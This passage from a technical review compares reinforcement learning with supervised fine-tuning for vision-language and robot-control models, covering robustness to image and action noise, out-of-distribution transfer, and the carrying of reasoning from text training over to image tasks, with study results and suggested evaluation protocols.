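| Two to eight distracting objects | 36.5% | 50.2% |
| Camera turned by 24° | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Camera turned by 28° | 20.6% | 32.9% |

For the camera tests, the team trained separate policies on angles up to 20°. Within that range both methods reached about 70%, so the benefit appeared only at unfamiliar angles. The improvement under new lighting is notable because the altered copies never varied it.

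Most of the gain comes from the invariance term. Average success over the first four conditions rose from 46.3% to 58.9% with the invariance term alone, to 48.0% with the sensitivity term alone, and to 62.9% with both. With moved targets, the sensitivity term alone lowered success from 56.5% to 53.3%. That drop could be due to chance, but the lack of a gain makes sense because the term rewards a different action whether or not it is the right one. The main comparison didn't give ordinary PPO the same altered images, so some of the improvement may come from seeing more varied scenes. All the results are from simulation, where the simulator identifies exactly which pixels belong to the target.

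### When errors become actions

A wrong answer about a photograph ends with the answer. A robot's mistake changes what its camera sees next, and the next action starts from there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, derive a limit on how much reward a policy can lose to disturbances. In simplified form:

```
lost reward ≤ constant × H × L^H
    × (starting error + policy drift + λ × image noise + σ × √d)
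```

H is the number of steps, and L is the largest factor by which a small deviation can grow in one step. λ measures how sharply the policy reacts to changes in the image, σ is the size of random errors in its movements, and d is the number of values that specify each movement. If L is 1.1 and a task takes 50 steps, L^H is about 117. The formula gives a worst-case bound that is too loose to predict success rates, but it shows why small errors matter more in long tasks.

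The method adds two penalties to PPO. One lowers λ by penalizing actions whose probability changes sharply with small changes in the image. The other limits how far the average action moves between updates. Lowering λ promotes only invariance, and a policy that ignored the image would have a λ of zero, so the reward for completing the task has to make the policy sensitive to image changes that matter for the task.

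The team added random noise to every robot movement in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. OpenVLA-OFT learned by imitation, and RIPT-VLA is an ordinary reinforcement learning method.

| Noise in each action | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.4% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| 0.2 | 52.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |
| 0.3 | 20.7% | 18.8% | 22.7% |

RobustVLA did best at each noise level, but by at most 5 points over RIPT-VLA and 2 over OpenVLA-OFT. The amount of noise mattered much more than the training method, since increasing it from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered every method's score by more than 65 points.

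The effect of altering images depended heavily on the type of change. RobustVLA succeeded in more than 95% of trials with changed colours, hidden regions or erased patches, in 82.6% with rotated images and in only 42.1% with shifted ones. A shift moves every object in the image, so a policy that correctly responds to position will reach for the wrong place unless it also detects that the whole view has moved. RIPT-VLA showed the same pattern and averaged 80.8% across the five changes, compared with 82.5% for RobustVLA.

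The benefit was clearer in tests that combined rotated images with action noise of 0.1. RIPT-VLA succeeded in 78.2% of trials and RobustVLA, with its penalties alone, in 78.7%. Success rose to 82.1% when RobustVLA also increased the training noise as the policy improved, so most of the gain came from gradual exposure to noise.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), who developed a different method with the same name, *RobustVLA*, tested robot policies against 17 disturbances and also found that errors in actions were the most damaging. A method that removes irrelevant parts of the image raised success under visual disturbances by 4 points on average but had no effect under other disturbances. The policy π0 failed completely in their tests at action noise of 0.1, while Zhang and colleagues report 77.5% success for π0 at the same nominal level. The setups evidently differ, so noise levels are hard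 to compare between the two studies.

### A test battery

An evaluator can run the following tests on the model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same questions each time.

1. **Neutral text.** Add "This is an image" before the question.
2. **Wrong and correct captions.** Use each with and without a disclaimer, and record how often the answer matches the wrong suggestion. Repeat the wrong captions with an instruction to rely on the image.
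3. **Altered reasoning.** Stop the trace, then start it with a false statement. Count the four combinations of trace and answer.
4. **Irrelevant image changes.** Vary blur, noise, background and viewpoint at several strengths, keeping only questions that people can still answer.
5. **Relevant image changes.** Edit one fact so that the correct answer changes. For video, shuffled frames can serve this purpose if the question depends on their order.
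6. **Action noise.** For a robot or a computer-using agent, disturb its actions and measure completed tasks.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text lowers accuracy | Sensitivity to the prompt's format | Fix this before interpreting the caption tests |
| Wrong captions lower accuracy and correct ones raise it | Reliance on the text's claims | Add both kinds to training and retest |
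| An instruction to use the image restores accuracy | Uncertainty about which source to follow | State the rule in the prompt and in training |
| The answer is right but the trace is wrong | The answer doesn't depend on the trace | Don't use the trace as an explanation |
| The answer and trace both repeat the false statement | Failure to check text against the image | Test whether the model can correct the statement when asked |
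| Neither irrelevant nor relevant image changes affect the answer | The model ignores the image | Measure blind accuracy |
| Both kinds of image change affect the answer | Oversensitivity to the image | Train with pairs of both kinds |
| Only strong blur or noise lowers accuracy | Lost visual detail | Compare with people on the same images |
| Action noise lowers success more than altered images do | Poor recovery from its own errors | Train with gradually increasing noise |

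Because the questions are the same in every condition, the evaluator should count how many answers change in each direction. Suppose that out of 500 questions, a misleading caption makes 40 correct answers wrong and corrects 20 others. Accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5, so the drop is probably real. The total of 60 changed answers is also worth reporting, because accuracy would stay the same if 30 answers changed in each direction.

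## Testing transfer to new tasks and visual conditions

The tests in the last section alter questions that a model can already answer. Deployed models also encounter tasks and images that differ systematically from their training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. Many researchers hold that reinforcement learning (RL) prepares a model for these better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. The best-known evidence comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025).

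### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu and colleagues trained the open model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and writes an equation that uses each card's number once to make 24. In V-IRL, it follows written directions through street-level photographs of real cities, deciding at each point whether to turn, walk forward or stop. Each task also has a version that replaces the images with text.

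The team changed either the rule or the appearance of each task:

- **Card rule:** In training, the jack, queen and king each count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them.
- **Card colour:** Training uses spades and clubs, and the test uses hearts and diamonds.
- **Direction rule:** The model trains with compass directions, such as "north", and has to use "left" or "slightly right" in the test.
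- **City:** Training uses 1,000 routes in New York. The test has 18 routes, two in each of nine cities. One of the nine is New York, but its two routes are not in the training set.

The prompt always states the current rule, so a model that follows its instructions has what it needs.

Training began with SFT and continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT on expert answers or PPO. During RL, a program checked each answer and gave brief feedback, and the model could try again, with up to five attempts in the card game and two in navigation. The table shows the percentage of correct steps for the direction rule and the percentage of hands or routes solved for the other shifts.

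| Shift | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card rule, text only | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card rule, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction rule, text only | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction rule, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Compared with the starting checkpoint, RL improved performance in all six tests and further SFT reduced it. In new cities, the RL-trained model also beat the V-IRL benchmark's previous best system, which scored 44.0% using a closed OpenAI model and specially written prompts.

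### How much the model learned to transfer

The city scores come from 18 routes and correspond to 3 successes at the start, 2 after more SFT and 14 after RL. The loss from SFT is therefore a single route. The gain from RL is too large to be luck, although the 95% interval around the 77.8% success rate is wide, from about 52% to 94%.

Under the new card rule, RL added only 3 to 3.5 points, and the model still failed on about 85% of hands. Under the new direction rule with images, it chose the right action at 45% of steps but completed at most 1% of routes. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, a ten-step route would succeed about 0.03% of the time (0.45^10).

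SFT's drop to 1.3% and 2.5% may overstate how poorly it transferred. Walking forward and stopping have the same names under both direction rules, so a model that had only memorized compass directions should still get those steps right. But an episode ends after two failed attempts at a step, so a model that fails the opening turn may never reach them.

"Memorizes" is also a stronger word than the evidence supports. Chu and colleagues define memorization as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but their main results measure accuracy, not copying. In the card game with images, SFT didn't learn the training version well either. They tried ten more runs, varying the learning rate and which parts of the model were frozen, and none showed a rising trend beyond 30%.

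Chu and colleagues found that RL made the model better at recognizing the cards, while SFT made it worse, and they attribute the improvement to an outcome-based reward. However, their reward subtracts 1.5 points when the model misreads the cards or fails to detect a landmark, so some of the visual improvement came from direct feedback on perception, which the usual right-or-wrong reward doesn't provide.

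The comparison holds estimated compute equal. With N for the number of parameters and D for numbers of tokens, the estimates are

```
SFT compute = 6N × (D_start + D_SFT)

RL compute = 6N × (D_start + D_RL) + 2N × λ × D_RL
```

The last term covers the responses that the model generates during RL, and λ is about 6 for the card game. Each RL token therefore takes 18N compute and each SFT token 6N, so at equal compute SFT trains on three times as many tokens. The extra training puts SFT at a disadvantage if it has started to overfit, and a developer would normally stop it earlier. Early stopping would narrow the gap but probably not close it, since the starting checkpoint is a lightly trained SFT model and RL outperformed it every time.

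### What the SFT stage and the retries contribute

Chu and colleagues also tried RL without any SFT on the text-only card game, and every run failed. The untrained Llama model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. They note that DeepSeek-R1 worked without SFT because it started from a different model.

Too much SFT was just as harmful. When SFT had pushed a checkpoint's accuracy under the new direction rule below 1%, RL from that checkpoint couldn't restore the lost ability, and the model kept answering by the old rule. This suggests using just enough SFT to settle the output format, and measuring out-of-distribution accuracy before RL begins.

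Transfer depended on retries more than the paper's title suggests. In the text-only card game, RL with a single attempt raised accuracy under the new rule by 0.48 points. With the same total compute, the gains were 2.15 points with three attempts, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. A developer whose model answers once, without feedback, should expect less transfer than the headline results imply.

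### The same comparison in mathematics

*Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (Ma, Chern and colleagues, 2025) similarly compared SFT and RL on 5,000 mathematics problems with diagrams. SFT trained the model to imitate worked solutions from textbooks, while RL used only a reward for the final answer and a penalty for non-English text. Each method made 30 passes through the problems, in three separate runs. The out-of-distribution test was 100 problems from MathVerse. The table gives accuracy with one attempt, averaged over all of training.

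| Model and test | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, familiar source | 16.0 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MathVerse | 11.0 | 9.6 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, familiar source | 35.0 | 31.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVerse | 28.0 | 15.0 | 31.8 |

With 100 problems, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the gains of 3 to 4 points from RL on MathVerse are uncertain. The 13-point loss from SFT on the newer model is much less likely to be noise. But SFT also lowered that model's accuracy on new problems from the familiar source. Training 30 times over on terse textbook solutions seems to have hurt a model that already reasoned better in its own way, which is a different problem from failing to transfer.

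With eight attempts per problem, the newer model solved 54.0% of the MathVerse problems before RL and 54.6% after. This fits the earlier finding that RL often makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve.

*Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports larger differences for a 3-billion-parameter model. On new datasets, SFT scored 52.3% and RL 64.2% in object detection, while SFT scored 77.2% and RL 94.7% in classification. The mathematics result is less reliable. One table puts the untrained model at 40.8% on the out-of-distribution questions and another puts it at 17.8%, so it is unclear whether SFT, at 30.8%, lowered or raised the score. RL reached 74.1%, well above both baseline figures. The learning rate for RL was also 20 times that for SFT, so it is hard to attribute RL's higher scores to the method alone.

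### Three kinds of change for a robot

"Out-of-distribution" covers changes that have little in common, and Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, separate them. They trained OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, to pick up an object and place it on a plate in simulation. Training varied the table, the object and the positions. The tests then introduced three groups of changes:

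- **Visual:** new tables, and textures laid over the objects or the whole image.
- **Semantic:** new objects, new containers, reworded instructions, and scenes with a second object or container.
- **Execution:** new starting positions for the objects or the robot arm, and an object that moves during the task.

SFT used 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, beyond which adding more did not help. RL used PPO, which did better than GRPO and DPO in this setting. The averages below are calculated from the success rates on individual tests, over three seeds.

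| Condition | SFT | RL | Relative loss, SFT | Relative loss, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Visual changes | 64.2% | 76.6% | 18% | 18% |
| Semantic changes | 54.0% | 72.8% | 31% | 22% |
| Execution changes | 39.8% | 78.3% | 49% | 17% |

Liu and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable on visual changes. Both policies lost a similar share of their success rate, so by this measure RL did not make the policy more robust to unfamiliar images. The RL policy still succeeded 12 points more often, which is the relevant result for someone choosing between the two.

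RL's largest advantage over SFT came when the object moved during the task. The RL policy succeeded in 74.5% of these trials, compared with 28.6% for the SFT policy. The planner's demonstrations contain no mistakes, so the SFT policy never saw how to recover from one, while the RL policy had practised recovering from its own failed grasps. The quantity of data matters less, because RL overtook SFT on unseen objects and tables after about 400,000 steps, compared with roughly 300,000 in the 16,000 demonstrations. Demonstrations that included failures and corrections might close much of the gap, but Liu and colleagues didn't test any or use a real robot.

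### Removing the hard examples from SFT

If the training data explain the robot result, they may explain others too. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that RL transfers better because it ignores some training examples. GRPO gets no signal from a question when every response earns the same reward, whereas SFT learns from every example, including those far beyond the model's ability.

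To test this, they sampled eight responses to each training question. They called a question easy if all eight were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. They used SFT to train a separate model on each group, with the same number of questions for each. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, in per cent, at naming the object in a picture. ImageNet supplied the training photographs, ImageNet-R contains drawings and other artistic versions, and ImageNet-A contains unusually difficult photographs.

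| SFT examples | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Training on medium and hard examples worked equally well for the familiar task, but the hard examples lowered performance on artistic images by 14 points. They also produced larger updates to the model throughout training. The harm was much smaller on a second task, drawing boxes around described objects. The 7B model's score fell by 1.0 point on one new dataset and rose by 0.4 on another.

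The team next trained on 10,000 examples per task and compared ordinary SFT, SFT on filtered data, and GRPO. The table shows accuracy averaged over four out-of-distribution tests, two for each task.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| SFT on everything | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4 | 61.1 |

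The paper reports an average of 62.1 for filtered SFT at 7B, but the four scores average 61.1. This correction reduces filtered SFT's lead over GRPO at 7B from 2.6 points to 1.6. At 3B the lead is 1.1 points, most of it from ImageNet-R. The tables don't report variation between runs. Filtered SFT was also 3.2 to 4.9 times faster than GRPO, including the time needed to sort the examples.

GRPO improved the starting model's average by less than a point, so "generalizes better" on these tests mostly means losing less of the model's original performance. On ImageNet-R, every method lowered the 7B model's accuracy.

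The results support filtering more strongly than they support the explanation of why RL transfers. Adding the easy examples back helped, although GRPO learns nothing from them, so a preference for medium difficulty can't fully explain the transfer. The explanation also fits some studies better than others. In Chu and colleagues' card game, different wrong answers lose from 1 to 3 points, so the model can still learn from a hand it never solves. Most of Lu and colleagues' runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. When they trained all the parameters of the 3B model, GRPO scored 50.6% on ImageNet-R and SFT on medium-difficulty examples scored 45.0%. At 7B the two were level.

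The mathematics comparison came out differently in an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who used SFT to imitate reasoning written by GLM-4.5, a large language model. Across six benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 53.9% with ordinary SFT, 55.3% with SFT on medium examples, and 53.1% with GRPO. In Ma and colleagues' study, SFT on textbook solutions had clearly lost to RL. The different training responses could plausibly explain why the results differ, though the two studies also used different data and trained for different lengths of time.

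### Skills that fail to combine

A model can master two skills and still fail when a question needs both. In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, ComPABench, to measure this. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models on 4,000 examples of each of two skills: adding up the areas of shapes in an image, and finding the shape on a grid nearest to a target. In the combined test, the model must give the total area of the target and its nearest neighbour.

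A second combined test also changes the objectives. The model has to find the shape farthest from the target, decide which of the two is larger, and give the larger one's area. The table shows percentage accuracy on questions with images.

| Training | Combined, 3B | Combined, 7B | New objectives, 3B | New objectives, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 13.0 | – | – |
| SFT | 2.2 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
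| RL | 17.4 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 40.4 |
| RL-Ground | 28.6 | 52.8 | 38.0 | 52.8 |

RL did better than SFT throughout but left a large gap between separate and combined questions. After RL, the 7B model answered 74.6% of the area questions and 83.2% of the position questions. If a combined question needed each skill once and errors were independent, the model would get about 62% right (0.746 × 0.832), twice the observed 31.2%. With the new objectives, the separate scores were 95% and 83.8%, and the same calculation gives about 80%, again twice the observed result. These estimates are rough because the combined questions don't use each skill exactly once. The first combined test requires two areas and an addition, while the second asks for only one area, which may be why the 7B model scored higher on the second, supposedly harder test.

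Images are a large part of the difficulty. When the same shapes were given as text in both training and testing, RL reached 93.0% on the combined questions at 3B and 81.2% at 7B. SFT reached only 0.6% and 2.2%, far below the untrained models' 49.4% and 46.4%. The SFT examples included a fixed pattern of reasoning for each skill, so the models may have learned to reproduce one pattern at a time, which would make them fail on questions that combine skills.

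Li and colleagues also alternated SFT and RL updates, starting from the SFT model. The resulting model scored 2.6% and 1.0% on the combined questions with images, which agrees with Chu and colleagues' finding that RL can't fix an overtrained checkpoint.

The last row of the table shows the paper's proposed remedy, RL-Ground, which makes the model describe the image before reasoning and rewards correct intermediate results, such as a shape's area or the distance between two shapes. At 7B, the intermediate reward alone raised combined accuracy from 31.2% to 39.6%, while the description alone lowered it to 28.0%, a drop small enough to be chance. Together they raised it to 52.8%, so the description helps when training also rewards the steps that use it. Rewarding those steps requires knowing the correct intermediate results, which is easy for computer-drawn shapes but takes a lot of work for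 photographs.

### Which part of the claim survives

The studies gave SFT and RL different material and held different things equal.

| Study | What SFT imitated | What SFT and RL had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Expert answers without retries | Estimated compute |
| Ma and colleagues | Textbook solutions | Passes through the problems |
| Liu and colleagues | Error-free robot demonstrations | Starting model and task |
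| Lu and colleagues | Correct labels, or a larger model's reasoning | Questions and number of updates |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed patterns of reasoning | One pass through the examples |

None of these studies matched both data and compute, and in one sense nobody can, because RL generates its own training responses. RL with a checkable reward consistently did less damage to performance outside the training data than unfiltered SFT on responses from another source. This was true for cards, street navigation, object recognition and robot control. The exception is Lu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where the SFT responses were good. The results don't support the stronger claim that RL as an algorithm learns general rules and SFT can't. Filtering the SFT data removed RL's advantage in several tests, and rule changes and combined skills remained hard for RL too.

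All these results concern tasks where a program can check the answer or action. None of the five studies trained a model on human preferences and then tested whether it stayed helpful, truthful or appropriately cautious on new kinds of image. The nearest evidence is from text. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and others in which language models trained on human feedback coped better with unfamiliar inputs but gave less varied responses. With images, preference training faces a further difficulty that checkable rewards avoid, because reward models often fail on unfamiliar datasets, as shown earlier. A preference-trained model may therefore not transfer as well as the navigation model did.

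### Designing a transfer test

A single out-of-distribution score can't show what failed, so it is better to change one thing at a time. Suppose a model has learned to read the value of the tallest bar in a chart.

1. **Set the reference.** Keep back ordinary questions of the trained kind, and use them to choose the checkpoint. Choosing it on the transfer questions would inflate the result.
2. **Change the rule.** Use the same charts but add an instruction, such as "striped bars count double". Also give the bar values in words, which shows whether the model can apply the rule when it doesn't have to read the chart.
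3. **Change the appearance.** Keep the questions and answers, and vary the colours, fonts and style of chart. Blur and noise belong in the robustness tests.
4. **Change the task.** Ask for the shortest bar, or the difference between two bars, on the original charts.
5. **Change the combination.** Train reading values and matching colours to a legend separately, then ask a question that needs both. Test each skill alone on the same charts, and compare the combined score with the product of the two.
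6. **Change two things together** only after measuring each alone.

The comparison should include the starting model, SFT on all the data, SFT without the hard examples, and RL. Each needs several training runs and the same number of attempts per question. For tasks with many steps, the report should give the share of tasks completed in full, because the share of correct steps can be fairly high even when the model completes almost no tasks.

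It also helps to calculate how much of the improvement carries over:

```
transferred share = gain on the changed test / gain on the reference test
```

In Lu and colleagues' 7B experiment, GRPO gained 12.5 points over the starting model on ImageNet and 2.5 on ImageNet-A, but lost 5.9 on ImageNet-R. As shares of the ImageNet gain, the changes on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R were 0.20 and −0.47. Comparing GRPO only with ordinary SFT would have hidden the loss, because GRPO scored higher than SFT on both datasets.

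## Transferring reasoning between text, images, video and audio

The tests in the last section changed the task or the appearance of the images, but usually kept the same kind of input as in training. A trainer may also want reasoning learned from text problems to carry over to images, or from images to sound. For a vision-language model, the options are to train on text and hope that it helps with images, to train on images, or to mix the two. Text problems with checkable answers are plentiful and take less computing, while good image problems are scarce. Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid (2025) observe in *VOLD* that most image datasets test only simple perception, such as naming the objects on a sofa.

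### Why text training could help with images

Image tokens and word tokens pass through the same language model, often called the backbone. Training on text changes the backbone's parameters, so a behavior learned from text problems, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, is also available when the prompt contains an image.

Training on text can only improve what the model does with the information it receives. Suppose a chart shows bars of 46 and 31, and the question asks for the difference. A model that reads both values correctly but subtracts them incorrectly may improve with text training. If the image tokens don't distinguish 46 from 40, the model could read 46 as 40 and answer 9 instead of 15, even if it subtracts correctly.

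Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Open Vision Reasoner*, measured reasoning habits directly, using GPT-4o to label reasoning traces for backtracking and for its visual counterpart, in which the model flags a possible mistake and returns to the image. Visual backtracking appeared almost as soon as text-only training began. Over all of training, the rate at which backtracking carried over to its visual form rose from 2.5% to 17.3%, while the rate for verification stayed near zero.

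Wei and colleagues suggest that backtracking transfers because the text solutions already contain phrases such as "let me visualize", even though those problems have no image. That explanation weakens the evidence for transfer, because a model can learn to write that it is looking at the image again without using the image any differently, and GPT-4o labels only the words. A better test would be to change the image and check whether the revised answer changes.

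### Training on text alone

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-REASONER*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on text alone. They first applied supervised fine-tuning on 114,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to mathematics, coding and science questions. They then applied GRPO on 57,000 mathematics questions, rewarding correct answers. The first stage took about 64 GPU-hours and the second about 1,800.

On MMMU-Pro, the exam benchmark with images, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 40.4% with fine-tuning alone, to 40.6% with reinforcement learning alone and to 42.5% with both. But when the same starting model was fine-tuned on medical text questions instead, about 17% of its responses on two medical text tests never ended because it kept rechecking its work. Cutting off its reasoning at a set length raised accuracy on both tests.

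Liu and colleagues tested whether the model had merely become better at answering without the image. They gave the untrained and trained models each question three times with the image hidden, removed the questions that a model consistently solved this way, and compared the two models on the rest. The last column below is calculated from their results, assuming they used the same decoding settings before and after the removal.

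| Benchmark | Gain on all questions | Gain on remaining questions | Share of the extra correct answers that came from removed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 3.4 | 2.1 | 59% |
| MMMU-Pro | 4.3 | 3.0 | 41% |
| MathVista | 6.2 | 2.7 | 68% |
| MathVision | 4.6 | 3.2 | 41% |

Some improvement remains on every benchmark after removing the questions that a model could answer without the visual input, so better blind guessing doesn't explain all of it. But those questions accounted for between two fifths and two thirds of the improvement. This share is probably a little too high, because the procedure by design removes questions that the trained model is good at. The gains on the remaining questions don't show that perception improved either, and the main results include no separate perception score.

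The size of a reported gain also depends on the starting score. On MathVista, Liu and colleagues measured 62.8% before training and 69.0% after, but Wei and colleagues measured 69.2% for the same untrained model. A different prompt or method of extracting answers can therefore change the score by as much as the whole reported gain. The MathVision result is more reliable because the two groups' starting scores differ by only half a point.

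### A text start followed by mixed training

Wei and colleagues used far more data with the same starting model. They fine-tuned only its language backbone on about 2 million text examples, whose solutions also came from DeepSeek-R1. Then they ran PPO for 900 iterations on about 300,000 problems, with and without images, and rewarded only the final answer. The released model averages the parameters of several checkpoints.

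Accuracy in visual mathematics rose from 25.5% to 51.8% on MathVision and from 41.1% to 54.6% on the MathVerse questions that put everything in the image, but by only 2.9 points on MathVista. Every reinforcement learning run started from the text-trained model, so the results don't show how much training on the same image problems would have raised accuracy without the text stage.

Perception got worse during the text stage, and mixed training repaired only part of the damage.

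| Test | Untrained | After text | After mixed RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (visual perception) | 53.7 | 51.5 | 54.1 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 69.3 | 63.1 | 65.5 |
| MME (broad perception score) | 1,659.7 | 1,549.8 | 1,559.1 |
| HallusionBench (illusions and false claims) | 49.0 | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Wei and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can effectively recover the loss, and it did on BLINK, but it recovered only 39% of the loss on RealWorldQA, 19% on POPE and 8% on MME. Scores on HallusionBench moved the other way, perhaps because many of its questions test careful reasoning as well as accurate perception.

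The text stage left the image encoder unchanged, so the loss must have occurred in the backbone. Text training can't add details that the encoder missed, and it can also make the backbone worse at using the details it gets.

Wei and colleagues also tracked training on two perception tasks, reading text in images and counting. The reward rose while the responses stayed about the same length, and they conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't yet scale for perception. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the reward did improve and a model doesn't need a longer response to read a sign correctly.

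### A teacher that can't see

VOLD transfers reasoning from a text-only teacher, Qwen3-8B, to a vision-language student, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The student first imitates the teacher's solutions to problems from a collection of 350,000. It then trains with GRPO for 60 steps on the same 57,000 mathematics questions that Liu and colleagues used. None of the training problems has an image, so the teacher can process all of them.

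During GRPO, the teacher also assesses the student's own responses. For each token, the algorithm compares the probabilities that the two models give it. Ignoring the limit on update size, the objective is

```
GRPO objective − β × (1 − r) × KL(teacher, student)
```

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The KL term replaces the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in a failed response, while the teacher can show which tokens it would have written differently. When the answer is correct the term disappears, so the student can keep a method that the teacher wouldn't have used. Both models must divide text into the same tokens, which limits the choice of teacher.

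The table gives averages over the eight visual benchmarks in the paper, calculated from the separate scores.

| Training of the 3B model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| GRPO on text | 38.8% |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1, then GRPO | 40.8% |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1, then GRPO with the Qwen3-8B teacher | 40.8% |
| Imitating the Qwen3-8B teacher | 33.7% |
| Imitating the Qwen3-8B teacher, then GRPO | 39.1% |
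| Full VOLD | 42.8% |

The teacher's guidance did not help a student that had learned to write like a different model. Bousselham and colleagues explain that such a student produces text the teacher would rarely generate, so the teacher's probabilities for that text carry little information. When the student had learned to write like the teacher, guidance during GRPO added 3.7 points. The advantage over the best recipe without a teacher was smaller, at 2.0 points, because imitating the teacher's unfiltered solutions had hurt the student's performance so much at the start.

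Two models that other groups trained on images, from the same starting point, averaged 39.4% and 39.9%. Training on text can therefore compete with training on the image data available in 2025, at least on benchmarks that mostly test mathematics and logic.

On MMStar, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 55.9% on reasoning questions but again fell on perception questions, from 58.4% to 54.4%. VLAA-Thinker, one of the image-trained models, showed the same pattern, scoring 53.2% on perception. Bousselham and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from training for reasoning in general, and cite the Qwen3-VL report as further documentation.

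One image-trained model is weak evidence for that conclusion, and there is a counterexample. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (Acuna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on over a million questions about objects and their positions in photographs, then applied GRPO. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 81.7% on V*-Bench, which tests fine detail, and from 74.5% to 83.8% on CV-Bench, but fell by 2.7 points on MMVP. Reasoning training doesn't have to weaken perception if the problems require close inspection of the image.

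Bousselham and colleagues also continued training VOLD on VLAA-Thinker's image problems. MathVista accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.4% and MathVerse accuracy from 37.9% to 38.7%. However, they mark VLAA-Thinker as having trained on part of MathVista and estimate that about 40% of its training images overlap with evaluation sets. The small improvement may come from that overlap, so it is weak evidence that training on images after text helps.

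### Copying part of an RL update

A trainer can also skip training the vision-language model and edit its parameters directly. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, start from three sets of language parameters: V from the vision-language model, B from a text model before reinforcement learning, and R from that text model afterwards. Ordinary merging moves V a small way towards R. That movement mixes two things, as this identity shows:

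```
R − V = (B − V) + (R − B)
```

Only R − B comes from reinforcement learning. B − V is a difference that existed before it.

The parameters form large matrices, and a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits each matrix of changes into separate directions ordered by size. Ji and colleagues keep only the largest direction and enlarge it until it is as big as the original change. If a matrix had two directions of sizes 4 and 3, the size of the whole change would be 5 (√(4² + 3²)), so they would drop the smaller direction and scale the larger from 4 to 5. In the real Qwen matrices, the typical enlargement was 2.36-fold. With U for the enlarged change, the new parameters are

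```
V + λ × (B − V) + λ × U
```

They chose λ = 0.05 using validation questions. The image encoder is unchanged. The procedure takes 90 seconds, not counting the time to train the text model and choose λ. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Benchmark | Unedited | With the whole RL change | With the largest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 75.0% | 76.7% | 81.0% |
| MathVerse | 42.0% | 45.3% | 52.0% |
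| MathVision | 37.5% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| DynaMath | 65.0% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
| MMStar | 54.8% | 55.9% | 59.7% |

Across three vision-language models and five benchmarks, the largest direction did better than the whole change in 12 of 15 comparisons. The benefit was smallest for Idefics2-8B, where two of the five scores were slightly lower. Random directions of the same size reduced Qwen's MathVista accuracy to about 74%, so the choice of direction matters. Perception hardly changed, with the score for reading text in scenes rising by 1.6 points and the scores on POPE and OCRBench, another reading test, moving by 0.1.

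Ji and colleagues interpret this as evidence that some parts of an RL update transfer between models better than others. The controls support that, but the result should be replicated independently because the unedited Qwen3-VL-8B had a surprisingly low score. It scored 54.8% on MMStar, while Bousselham and colleagues measured 55.9% for the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. If the test settings lowered the unedited model's score, part of the gain may only make up for that loss.

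When λ is 1 in the formula, V cancels out and the new parameters are B + U. The edited layers then come entirely from a text model that had no training on images, but the combined model still scored 75.2% on MathVista, level with the unedited vision-language model. That would be a remarkable result in its own right, but the paper doesn't discuss it. The paper also doesn't test performance with the images withheld, so better answers from text alone could account for some of the improvement.

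### From images to text

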